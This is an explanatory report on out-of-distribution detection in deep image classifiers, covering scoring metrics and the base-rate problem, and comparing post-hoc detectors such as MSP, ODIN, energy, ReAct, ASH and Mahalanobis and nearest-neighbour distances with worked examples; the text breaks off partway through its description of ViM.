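# Out-of-distribution detection in deep neural networks and its reliability

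## What does out-of-distribution mean, and how is a detector scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on, so that someone can withhold or check the model's answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the term to 2017 and give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The classifier should decline to label a selfie, but without OOD detection it will name a dish.

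A classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, even when none of them fits the input. If a network trained to tell cats from dogs is shown an aeroplane, it will still answer "cat" or "dog". Ordinary testing doesn't reveal this problem, because the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures and all of them show cats or dogs. The closed-world assumption is that the pictures a network receives in use will also be like this, and it fails once users can submit any picture they like.

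Inside the network, a picture passes through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list that reaches the final layer is the picture's feature vector, and the space of all such vectors is the feature space. The final layer combines the features into one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_N$ into probabilities:

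$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f_j}}$$

Suppose the classifier gives the aeroplane picture a logit of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Since $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^1$ about 2.7, the probability of "cat" is 54.6/(54.6 + 2.7), or 95%. The probabilities must sum to one over the listed classes, so the 95% means only that the picture scored higher as a cat than as a dog. Such high values are common. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its top class an average probability of 91%.

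A detector extends the classifier with a score for each input and a threshold. The score can come from the logits, the features or elsewhere; the simplest is the top softmax probability. Here a high score means a familiar input, so the detector accepts inputs that score above the threshold as in-distribution (ID) and flags the rest as OOD. (Many papers use the opposite sign, which only reverses the inequality.) The classifier handles accepted inputs as usual, so a post-hoc detector, which takes its score from an already trained network without retraining it, doesn't change the classifier's answers on those inputs.

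### What counts as different

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) in the earlier literature, so they proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark suite covering some 40 detection methods. Their definition uses the joint distribution of inputs and labels. One distribution is OOD relative to another if, for any share below 100%, some region holds more than that share of the first distribution's probability and essentially none of the second's. More simply, the two do not overlap. For example, a picture of a car paired with the label "car" has probability zero under the distribution of an animal dataset.

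Taken literally, this definition covers too much. If every training photograph is sharp, blurred photographs of dogs have zero probability under the training distribution, so they count as OOD. Yet Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as ID because "dog" is still one of the classes. In practice, the labels determine what counts as OOD, and Yang and colleagues hold that for most tasks "distribution" should mean the distribution of labels.

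Semantic shift is a change in what the input shows, such as a class the model never saw in training. Covariate shift is a change in how the input looks that leaves its correct label the same, such as blur, a new drawing style or a different scanner. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. For a vision system trained only on daytime images without bicycles, a bicycle is a semantic shift and night is a covariate shift, which can worsen performance even on classes from its training data.

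Most OOD detection targets semantic shift, because people generally want a classifier to handle a blurry photo of a dog. Yang and colleagues also offer a looser definition, which covers inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Under this definition, covariate shift can also be a reason to flag an input. For example, a hospital may prefer that a diagnostic model refuse any scan from an unfamiliar machine, even one that shows a familiar disease. The line between the two shifts also depends on the list of classes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), which grades both shifts by degree, gives the examples of "beach" and "snow", which are labels in the large image collection ImageNet-21K but only background in other datasets.

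Outliers are also called near-OOD if they closely resemble the training classes and far-OOD if they plainly do not. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues count the photographs of other objects in CIFAR-100 as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers and textures as far. ImageNet has a thousand classes and no obvious way to rank resemblance to them, so they sorted the outlier sets by how well existing detectors did on them. The near sets for ImageNet are therefore harder by definition, and detectors' worse results on them are not a separate finding. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) uses "adjacent" for even closer outliers, which may share almost every feature with the training data, such as the same face with a different expression.

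Several neighbouring fields use much the same vocabulary. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one class. A system that inspects factory parts, for example, only has to tell sound parts from defective ones, and its training data may contain a few unnoticed defects, as Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Open-set recognition has nearly the same goal as OOD detection, since the classifier must reject unknown classes while still sorting the known ones, but the tests differ. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset's classes into known and unknown, while OOD researchers take their outliers from other datasets. Misclassification is a separate problem. If a network trained on cats and dogs takes a cat for a dog, the cat is still ID.

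### Measuring how well a detector separates the two

Accuracy is a poor way to score a detector. If one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore adopted existing measures that don't give such a detector a high score, and nearly everyone since has done the same.

The main metric is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting one half. Suppose four ID pictures score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and two outliers score 0.92 and 0.60. The outlier at 0.60 ranks below all four ID pictures, and the one at 0.92 ranks below two. The detector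 therefore orders six of the eight pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 75%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

AUROC needs no threshold and stays the same if ID and OOD swap roles, so it suits comparisons between papers. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, detection by top softmax probability reached an AUROC of 85% on far-OOD and 76% on near-OOD images for ImageNet. For CIFAR-100 the order reversed, with 78% on far-OOD and 80% on near-OOD images. The near and far groups for CIFAR-100 were based on image content, and the images that look nearer to a person were slightly easier to detect.

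AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, not on how far apart the ID and outlier scores are. A detector that gives every ID input 0.99 and every outlier 0.01 scores 100%, and so does one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) argue that the second detector is much riskier to use, since a perfect AUROC guarantees only that at least one error-free threshold exists for that test set. Their alternative metric averages the two error rates over all thresholds, so a detector with a wider gap gets a better result. They concede that rescaling the scores changes this metric even when the ranking stays the same.

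The AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common outliers are in the test set. If OOD is the class of interest, precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. The chance level of the AUPR is roughly the share of the test set that belongs to the class of interest. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector had an AUROC of 95% both in separating CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of scenes and in separating film reviews from product reviews. Its AUPR for outliers was 97% in the photograph test, where 67% of the inputs were outliers, but 60% in the review test, where 11% were. An AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing the share of outliers and which class is the class of interest.

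The third common measure, FPR@95, is the false positive rate at one fixed threshold, but papers differ on which class counts as positive. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ID as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD as positive, so theirs is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of outliers. Zhang and colleagues also treat OOD as positive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that these are different metrics, and results from one can't be compared directly with results from the other.

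This report follows Liang and colleagues in defining FPR@95 as the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. This convention is practical because setting the threshold requires only spare ID data, whereas setting one to catch 95% of outliers requires a sample of the outliers the detector will face.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues applied such a threshold to ODIN, the detector that Liang and colleagues had introduced, using a network trained on CIFAR-10. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN missed 4% of the outliers from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, and 51% of those from SVHN, a set of house-number images. Its AUROC on SVHN was still 90%, on the border between "good" and "excellent" on the rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel had suggested but called debatable.

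### How many flags are right

FPR@95 does not measure how often a flagged input is OOD, which matters most to whoever has to deal with the flags. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, the detector wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, or 495. With an FPR@95 of 17%, close to the 17.3% that Liang and colleagues measured for ODIN on a CIFAR-100 network with cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as outliers, it accepts 17 of the 100 outliers and flags the other 83. Of the 578 flagged inputs, 83 are OOD, or about one in seven.

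A better score would not help much at this threshold. With an FPR@95 of zero, the detector would catch all 100 outliers among 595 flags, but only one flag in six would be right. The rest would be false alarms, because the threshold flags 5% of a very large pool of ordinary inputs. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins, concluding that the false-alarm rate limits such a system. For half the flags to be right in the example, with 83 outliers still caught, the detector could raise only 83 false alarms, a rate of 0.84%. Loosening the threshold that far would also let more outliers through.

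Everything changes when outliers are more common, though the detector and its threshold stay the same:

| OOD inputs among 10,000 | ID inputs wrongly flagged | OOD inputs caught | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 500 | about 8 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 495 | 83 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 830 | 65% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 4,150 | 94% |

AUROC and FPR@95 are identical in all four rows. Most flags are correct once outliers make up more than about 5.7% of the inputs, and test sets often contain a much higher share. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used one outlier for every five ID examples. At that ratio, about 77% of the flags from the detector in the table would be correct. It is hard to tell from the benchmark figure whether the same detector would be useful where one input in a thousand is an outlier.

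The 5% false-alarm rate isn't fixed either. One cause, identified in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), is that a single threshold produces different false-alarm rates for different classes, so the overall rate changes with the mix of classes. In the example, a rise from 5% to 6% adds 99 false alarms, more than the number of outliers the detector catches.

Of the 9,422 accepted inputs, 17 (0.18%) are OOD, compared with 1% of inputs before detection. Whether this reduction is worth 495 needless checks depends on the burden of a check and the harm of a missed outlier. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives a formulation that assigns a weight to each kind of error and minimises the weighted sum, but someone still has to choose the weights.

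## What does a classifier's output reveal about an unfamiliar input?

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline for later methods. It needs no examples of outliers.

An outlier's maximum softmax probability (MSP) means very little as a probability. The digit classifier gave random noise an average MSP of 91%, but nothing in the noise favored any of the ten digits, so a sensible output would have been about 10% for each. The MSP still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank. If most real digits score above 99%, an image scoring 91% ranks below most of them, and a threshold of 98% would flag it.

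Hendrycks and Gimpel's other experiments show the same gap between the size of the MSP and its usefulness for ranking:

| Classifier trained on | Outliers | Average MSP of outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Uniform random noise | 83% | 99% |
| Handwritten digits | Gaussian random noise | 91% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 92% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
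| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| Newswire text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Newswire text | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |

The CIFAR-100 classifier gave the scenes a lower MSP than the CIFAR-10 classifier did, but it separated them less well from CIFAR-100 images. This is probably because it was also less confident on those images, about a fifth of which it misclassified. The newswire classifier labelled each word with its part of speech. Blog posts use mostly the same words as newspapers, in much the same way, so the classifier was nearly as confident on blog posts as on newswire, and detection was not far above chance.

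A low MSP can also come from an ordinary input that is hard to classify. On CIFAR-10 test images, the MSP separated correct from incorrect classifications with an AUROC of 93%. A later section discusses whether scores like this measure unfamiliarity at all.

Confidence also does not have to fall as inputs become less like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) for networks built with ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. They showed that multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor brings the probability the network assigns to some class arbitrarily close to 100%. This happens because the network becomes a linear function once the input is scaled up far enough, so the gaps between its logits keep growing as the factor increases. The theorem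 does not directly cover images, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

### ODIN: temperature and a nudge to the input

Liang and colleagues kept the softmax score but made two changes to how ODIN computes it. The first is to divide every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

Training uses $T = 1$, while ODIN uses values as high as 1,000. A higher $T$ flattens all the probabilities, but it can also change which of two inputs scores higher. Suppose a classifier has four classes: dog, cat, car and truck. A photograph of a dog gets logits (10, 8, 0, 0), because dogs look like cats and nothing like vehicles. An outlier gets (6, 2, 2, 2). At $T = 1$ the dog's MSP is 88% and the outlier's is 95%, so the detector ranks them in the wrong order. At $T = 1{,}000$ the scores are 25.14% and 25.08%. The difference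 is tiny, but the dog now scores higher, so a threshold can separate the two.

Liang and colleagues explain the change with an approximation that holds at high temperatures $T$, where the score rises with $U_1 - U_2/2T$. Here $U_1$ is the average gap between the top logit and the others, and $U_2$ is the average squared gap. ID images tend to have a larger $U_1$, which raises their score. For a given $U_1$, they also tend to have a larger $U_2$, because some of the other classes resemble the right one and some don't, and this lowers their score. A high temperature makes the $U_2$ term negligible. In the example, $U_1$ is 7.3 for the dog and 4 for the outlier.

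Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) introduced a much newer score, LogitGap, in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It uses $U_1$ directly, the average gap between the top logit and the rest. They refine it by averaging over only the highest few logits, since the logits of the least likely classes are similar for ID and OOD inputs and mostly add noise.

ODIN's second change is to the input. The detector adjusts each pixel very slightly in whichever direction raises the softmax score of the predicted class:

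$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and $\varepsilon$ is the step size, which was 0.0012 in one of the main experiments. The step raises every input's score by an amount roughly proportional to how steeply the score changes with the pixels. The slope tends to be steeper for ID images, so their scores rise more. If the step is too large, this approximation no longer holds and detection gets worse.

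On a DenseNet (a standard image classifier design) trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as outliers, ODIN cut FPR@95 from the baseline's 34.7% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues had chosen $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images held out from each outlier set, so the detector was tuned on images from the same source it was tested on. They report that the choice of tuning outliers seemed unimportant. The gain was much smaller when the outliers were similar to the training data. With 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes as ID and the other 20 as outliers, ODIN lowered the DenseNet's FPR@95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

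### Maximum logit and energy

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, at any temperature. For example, the logits (5, 1, 0) and (10, 6, 5) both give a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 97.6%, because adding 5 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when softmax normalizes. If large logits mean that the network found strong evidence for some class, the second input looks more familiar, but no score computed from the softmax probabilities can distinguish the two.

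One remedy is to use the largest logit as the score, here 5 against 10. This also helps when classes are similar. An image that fits two classes equally well, with logits (10, 10, 0), has an MSP of only 50%, but its maximum logit is still 10. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested this score in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019), using high-resolution images and hundreds of classes. It outperformed earlier detection methods in ordinary classification, in labelling images that contain several kinds of object, and in picking out unfamiliar objects within a scene.

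The energy score uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as the logarithm of the denominator of softmax:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{f_i(x)}$$

Energy itself has the opposite sign, as in physics, so familiar inputs have low energy and a high energy score. The two inputs above have energy scores of $\log 152.1 = 5.02$ and 10.02. When one class dominates, the energy score is close to the maximum logit. The gap is larger when several classes have high logits, as with (10, 10, 0), where the energy score is 10.7.

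The logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. For the first input, this is $5 - 5.02$, or about $-0.02$, the logarithm of 0.976. The maximum logit and the energy score both tend to be higher for ID inputs, so the subtraction cancels much of the difference between ID and OOD inputs. Liu and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 image and a house-number image whose MSPs were 1.0 and 0.99, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

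Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score is higher on familiar inputs because training raises it on the training data. Training raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, and the largest logit dominates the sum. But the standard training loss, like softmax, depends only on differences between logits. A network could add the same constant to all of an image's logits, with a different constant for each image, without changing its loss. The overall height of the logits is therefore a by-product of training that the loss does not control.

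In practice the by-product was useful. Liu and colleagues took a WideResNet, another standard classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, and tested it without retraining on six outlier sets of textures, house numbers and scenes. Replacing the MSP with the energy score cut the average FPR@95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, slightly better than the 35.7% they measured for ODIN, and the energy score had no settings to tune. The average AUROC rose much less, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and on two of the six sets it fell: from 88.5% to 85.2% on textures and from 91.9% to 91.0% on house numbers. The energy score was better at the one threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, but only slightly better at ranking overall. On CIFAR-100 the average FPR@95 was still 73.6%, down from 80.4%. (Liu and colleagues also trained networks on outliers to widen the gap in energy, which belongs with the training methods in a later section.)

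### Clipping the activations: ReAct

The final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the unit activations in the feature vector, plus a constant. A few very large activations can therefore raise the logits, and the energy score with them, even when the rest of the feature vector looks nothing like the training data.

Sun, Guo and Li (2021) found this pattern when they compared activations for *ReAct*. In a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, trained on ImageNet, the average activation was nearly the same across units for ID images. For outliers it varied a lot from unit to unit, and some units had sharp peaks. Their detector works as follows:

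1. Run ID images through the network and find the value $c$ that 90% of their activations fall below. For the ResNet-50, $c$ was 1.0.
2. For each new input, replace every activation above $c$ with $c$.
3. Pass the clipped features to the final layer and compute the energy score.

Clipping lowers the activations of outliers more than those of in-distribution images, because the highest activations make up a larger share of the outliers' total. Adding clipping to the energy score reduced the average FPR@95 over four outlier sets from 58.4% to 31.4%. The rate fell from 55.7% to 20.4% on plant images from iNaturalist, but only from 53.7% to 47.3% on textures.

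Detection depends heavily on the cut-off. Clipping at the 80th percentile gave an FPR@95 of 41.5%, while clipping at the 65th gave 74.6%, worse than no clipping. Sun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile using images of random noise, so they did not need a sample of the test outliers. Clipping also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this loss by classifying accepted inputs with their original activations.

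Sun and colleagues trace the peaks partly to batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using averages and variances from the training data that are wrong for outliers. When they recomputed these statistics on a batch of outliers, the peaks disappeared, and the AUROC on iNaturalist reached 99.6%, against 96.2% for ReAct and 90.0% for plain energy. This method isn't a usable detector, because it needs a batch of inputs already known to be outliers. Batch normalisation also can't be the whole explanation, because networks with two other kinds of normalisation had similar peaks.

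### Pruning and scaling: ASH

ASH, short for activation shaping, changes the other end of the range. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set most of an input's activations to zero, often the lowest 90%, and keep the rest. The cut-off is a percentile of that input's own activations, so unlike ReAct the method needs no statistics from the training data. There are three versions:

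- ASH-P leaves the surviving activations as they are.
- ASH-B sets them all to the same value, chosen so that the total stays the same as before pruning.
- ASH-S multiplies them all by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the sum of all the activations divided by the sum of the survivors.

On the ImageNet test that ReAct used, ASH-P reduced the average FPR@95 from 58.4% to 50.3%, while ASH-B and ASH-S both reduced it to about 23%. Replacing the activations that survived pruning with random numbers between 0 and 10 still reduced it to 45.4%. Much of the useful information therefore lies in which units are most active, regardless of their exact values.

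Djurisic and colleagues offered no firm explanation of why this works. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, argue that scaling improves detection and pruning makes it worse. Their method, SCALE, multiplies all the activations by $e^r$ and prunes none. To illustrate the reasoning, suppose a network has four units and one logit, which is the sum of the activations. An ID image has activations (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6), and an outlier has (3.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0). ReAct clips at 1, and the other methods use a threshold that only the top two activations exceed.

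| Method | Logit of ID image | Logit of outlier |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| ReAct | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| ASH-P | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| ASH-S | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| SCALE | 17.5 | 9.3 |

Without pruning or scaling, the outlier looks more familiar than the ID image. Pruning makes this worse, because it removes almost half of the ID image's total and almost none of the outlier's. But the same difference gives the ID image a much larger $r$ (1.76 against 1.03), so scaling puts the two in the right order. Results for pruning on real networks are mixed. Xu and colleagues found that AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more, but Djurisic and colleagues measured a gain from pruning alone.

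The example works only because the outlier's activation is concentrated in one unit. Xu and colleagues prove that scaling helps under a related condition: the mean of the activations, divided by their standard deviation, must be higher for ID inputs than for outliers. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, checked this in four standard test set-ups and found that it held in only one. On ImageNet, outliers had higher peaks than ID images, as in the example. On CIFAR-10 they had lower peaks. The AUROCs that Guglielmo and Masana measured differ accordingly, even though they gave ASH and SCALE their best settings:

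| Network and training data | Energy alone | ReAct | ASH-P | ASH-S | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 89% | 89% | 83% | 85% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84% | 87% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 72% | 79% | 22% | 23% | 69% |

Neither meeting nor failing the condition reliably predicts whether SCALE helps. SCALE beat plain energy in three of the four set-ups, so it must have helped in at least two where the condition failed.

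The ViT-B/16 in the last row is a vision transformer, whose final features can be negative. ASH's AUROC of 22% is far below chance, so it usually ranked the outliers as more familiar than the ID images. Guglielmo and Masana attribute this to the ratio $r$, which can take almost any value when negative activations cancel positive ones. But ASH-P did just as badly without $r$, while SCALE, which uses $r$ without pruning, scored close to plain energy. Most of the drop probably came from setting the negative activations to zero.

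Guglielmo and Masana's alternative replaces an input's largest activation with the average largest activation over ID images, its second largest with the average second largest, and so on. Every input then has the same set of values, so inputs differ only in which unit holds which value. The method has no settings to tune. It reached an AUROC of 81% on the vision transformer and 90% on CIFAR-10, though on the ResNet-50 it was behind SCALE, at 87%.

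## How do distances between internal features reveal unfamiliar inputs?

Methods that alter the activations, such as ReAct and ASH, still compute their final score from the logits, and the last layer loses information. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so many different feature vectors produce exactly the same logits. Distance-based detectors skip the last layer. They record where the training images lie in feature space and flag an input whose feature vector is far from all of them.

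### The Mahalanobis distance

Features vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so the same ordinary distance can be unremarkable in one direction and extreme in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each direction in units of the data's own spread. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on it:

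1. Run the training images through the network and record each feature vector $f(x)$.
2. Average the vectors of each class $c$ to get the class mean $\mu_c$.
3. Subtract from every vector the mean of its class, and compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all these differences. It describes how features vary within a class.
4. For a new input, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.
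5. Flag the input if this smallest distance exceeds a threshold, usually the one that accepts 95% of spare ID images.

The squared distance to class $c$ is

$$d_c(x) = (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose the feature space has two dimensions and a class has its mean at (0, 0). Its variance is 4 in the first dimension and 0.25 in the second, with no correlation, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) scores $3^2/4 = 2.25$, and the point (0, 2) scores $2^2/0.25 = 16$. Although (0, 2) is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, it is four standard deviations away, while (3, 0) is one and a half. If the class is Gaussian, 95% of its members score below 6.0, and a threshold of 6.0 accepts (3, 0) and flags (0, 2). If another class with the same variances had its mean at (0, 3), (0, 2) would score 4 against that class, and the detector would accept it.

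All classes share one covariance matrix partly out of necessity. ImageNet has roughly a thousand training images per class, fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, and a covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than features has no inverse.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by its link to softmax. If the features of every class are Gaussian with the same covariance, then the class probabilities given the features take exactly the softmax form. The converse doesn't hold, because features can suit a softmax layer without being Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues conclude only that the features "might" be Gaussian. As evidence, they assigned test images to the class with the nearest mean by this distance, which matched softmax's accuracy.

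For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as outliers, the distance in the final features gave an FPR@95 of 45.5%, better than the MSP's 67.5% but much worse than ODIN's 13.5%. Adding a small change to the input, like ODIN's, and a weighted sum of distances from several layers brought it down to 3.6%. Both additions needed tuning, which Lee and colleagues did on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 outliers from the test source. They also tried replacing the tuning outliers with images altered to fool the classifier. With a CIFAR-100 network and house numbers, this raised the FPR@95 from 8.1% to 58.1%, still below the MSP's 79.7%.

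Later detectors mostly use the final features alone. On an ImageNet classifier, *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reported an average AUROC of 87% with the final features but 56% with lower layers included.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis detector often does poorly on near-OOD inputs. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) examined a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 images as outliers. The detector's AUROC was 75%, compared with 80% for the MSP. They split the distance into contributions from each direction in feature space. In the 120 directions with the most variance, outliers lay farther from the class means than ID images did. In the remaining directions, the two were about equally far. Because the detector sums over all directions, the uninformative ones obscured the difference.

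Their remedy is to subtract a second distance:

$$d_c^{\text{rel}}(x) = d_c(x) - d_0(x)$$

Here $d_0$ is the Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, ignoring the classes. In a direction where the classes don't differ, the class Gaussians and the overall Gaussian are nearly identical, so that direction's contributions to the class distance and to $d_0$ cancel.

For example, take two classes with means at (5, 0) and (−5, 0) and a variance of 1 in both dimensions. Only the first dimension tells the classes apart. An ID point at (6, 3) has a squared distance of $1 + 9 = 10$ from its class mean, while an outlier at (2, 0), between the classes, has a squared distance of $3^2 = 9$ from the same mean, so plain Mahalanobis distance ranks the outlier as more familiar. With both classes pooled, the variance in the first dimension is 26, so $d_0$ is $36/26 + 9 = 10.4$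 for the ID point and $4/26 = 0.2$ for the outlier. Subtracting $d_0$ gives relative distances of −0.4 and 8.8, which correctly rank the ID point as more familiar. A deviation of 3 in one uninformative dimension is rare, but a network has hundreds of such dimensions, and their small deviations add up.

The relative distance raised the AUROC from 75% to 81% on the CIFAR-100 network and from 53% to 69% on a network that classifies DNA sequences. In both cases it only just beat the MSP, which scored 80% and 67%. The gains were largest on networks pre-trained on a large general dataset and never trained on the ID classes. With features from BERT, a pre-trained language model, the AUROC for spotting user requests outside a list of known intents rose from 75% to 92%. After Ren and colleagues trained BERT further on the known intents, the plain and relative distances both reached about 98%. They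 suggest that this extra training removes most of the uninformative directions. The DNA task was an exception, where the relative distance still beat the plain distance by 16 points.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix used to compute Mahalanobis distance. Across four near-OOD tests with a ResNet-18, this raised the average AUROC from 69% with plain Mahalanobis distance to 80%.

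### Nearest neighbours

A detector can also do without the Gaussian model and compare an input with the training images directly. This is the method of Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They had tested whether the feature vectors of each class follow a Gaussian, and every class failed at the 5% significance level. (With thousands of vectors per class, even a slight departure fails such a test, so the result doesn't say how much the departure harms detection.)

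A $k$-nearest-neighbor detector rescales every training feature vector to length 1 and stores it. It rescales a new input's vector the same way, finds the distance to the $k$-th nearest stored vector, and flags the input if that distance is above a threshold. The detector does not require class labels.

Without rescaling the feature vectors to length 1, the FPR@95 was 61 points worse. Sun and colleagues explain that ID images in their network had longer feature vectors than outliers, and long vectors can lie far apart even when they point the same way. For example, (12, 0) and (8, 0) point the same way but are 4 apart, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular but only about 1.4 apart. After rescaling, the first two vectors are identical and the other two are still 1.4 apart.

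The number $k$ sets how many training images must lie near an input for it to count as familiar. With $k = 1$, a single odd training image can make an outlier look familiar, while with a very large $k$, the $k$-th nearest image lies outside the input's own class. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The best value depends on how many vectors the detector stores. When it stored a random 1% of the ImageNet training set, the best $k$ was 10.

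Storage is the main drawback. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and storing a vector of 2,048 four-byte features for each takes 10.5 gigabytes. The class means and covariance matrix of the Mahalanobis detector take about 25 megabytes. But the random 1% sample, which takes about 105 megabytes, detected outliers just as well as the full set, with an FPR@95 of 54.3% against 54.7%. The network takes 7 milliseconds per image, and using the sample added no measurable time. The total was 10 milliseconds with the full set and 36 with the Mahalanobis detector.

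How well the method works depends on how the network was trained. On an ordinary ResNet-50, it was far better than Mahalanobis but not clearly better than the energy score:

| FPR@95 on ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Textures | Places | Average of four outlier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 53.7% | 64.9% | 58.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.8% | 98.4% | 87.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 10.9% | 78.2% | 54.7% |

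The nearest-neighbour detector's average AUROC was 84%, below the energy score's 86%. ReAct's average FPR@95 on the same four sets was 31.4%. Supervised contrastive training, which draws the feature vectors of each class together, greatly improved the nearest-neighbour detector, lowering its FPR@95 to 38.5%, against 63.2% for a Mahalanobis detector on the same network. Clipping the activations as in ReAct lowered it further, to 26.5%. The method is much less useful to someone who cannot retrain the network.

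### ViM: features and logits together

The energy score was better on photographs of places, and nearest neighbours on textures. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of split between logits and features. Logits miss any change in the features that the last layer ignores. Distances that ignore the classes, in turn, miss how closely an input resembles any one of them. Their detector, ViM (virtual-logit matching), combines the two by adding an imaginary "unknown" class to the classifier:

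1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the constants in the last layer disappear.
2. Find the directions in which the training features extend the most. Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 directions for feature spaces of more than 1,500 dimensions, and 512 for smaller ones.
3. Remove those directions from the input's feature vector. The length of what remains, the residual, is large if the vector points somewhere that training vectors rarely do.
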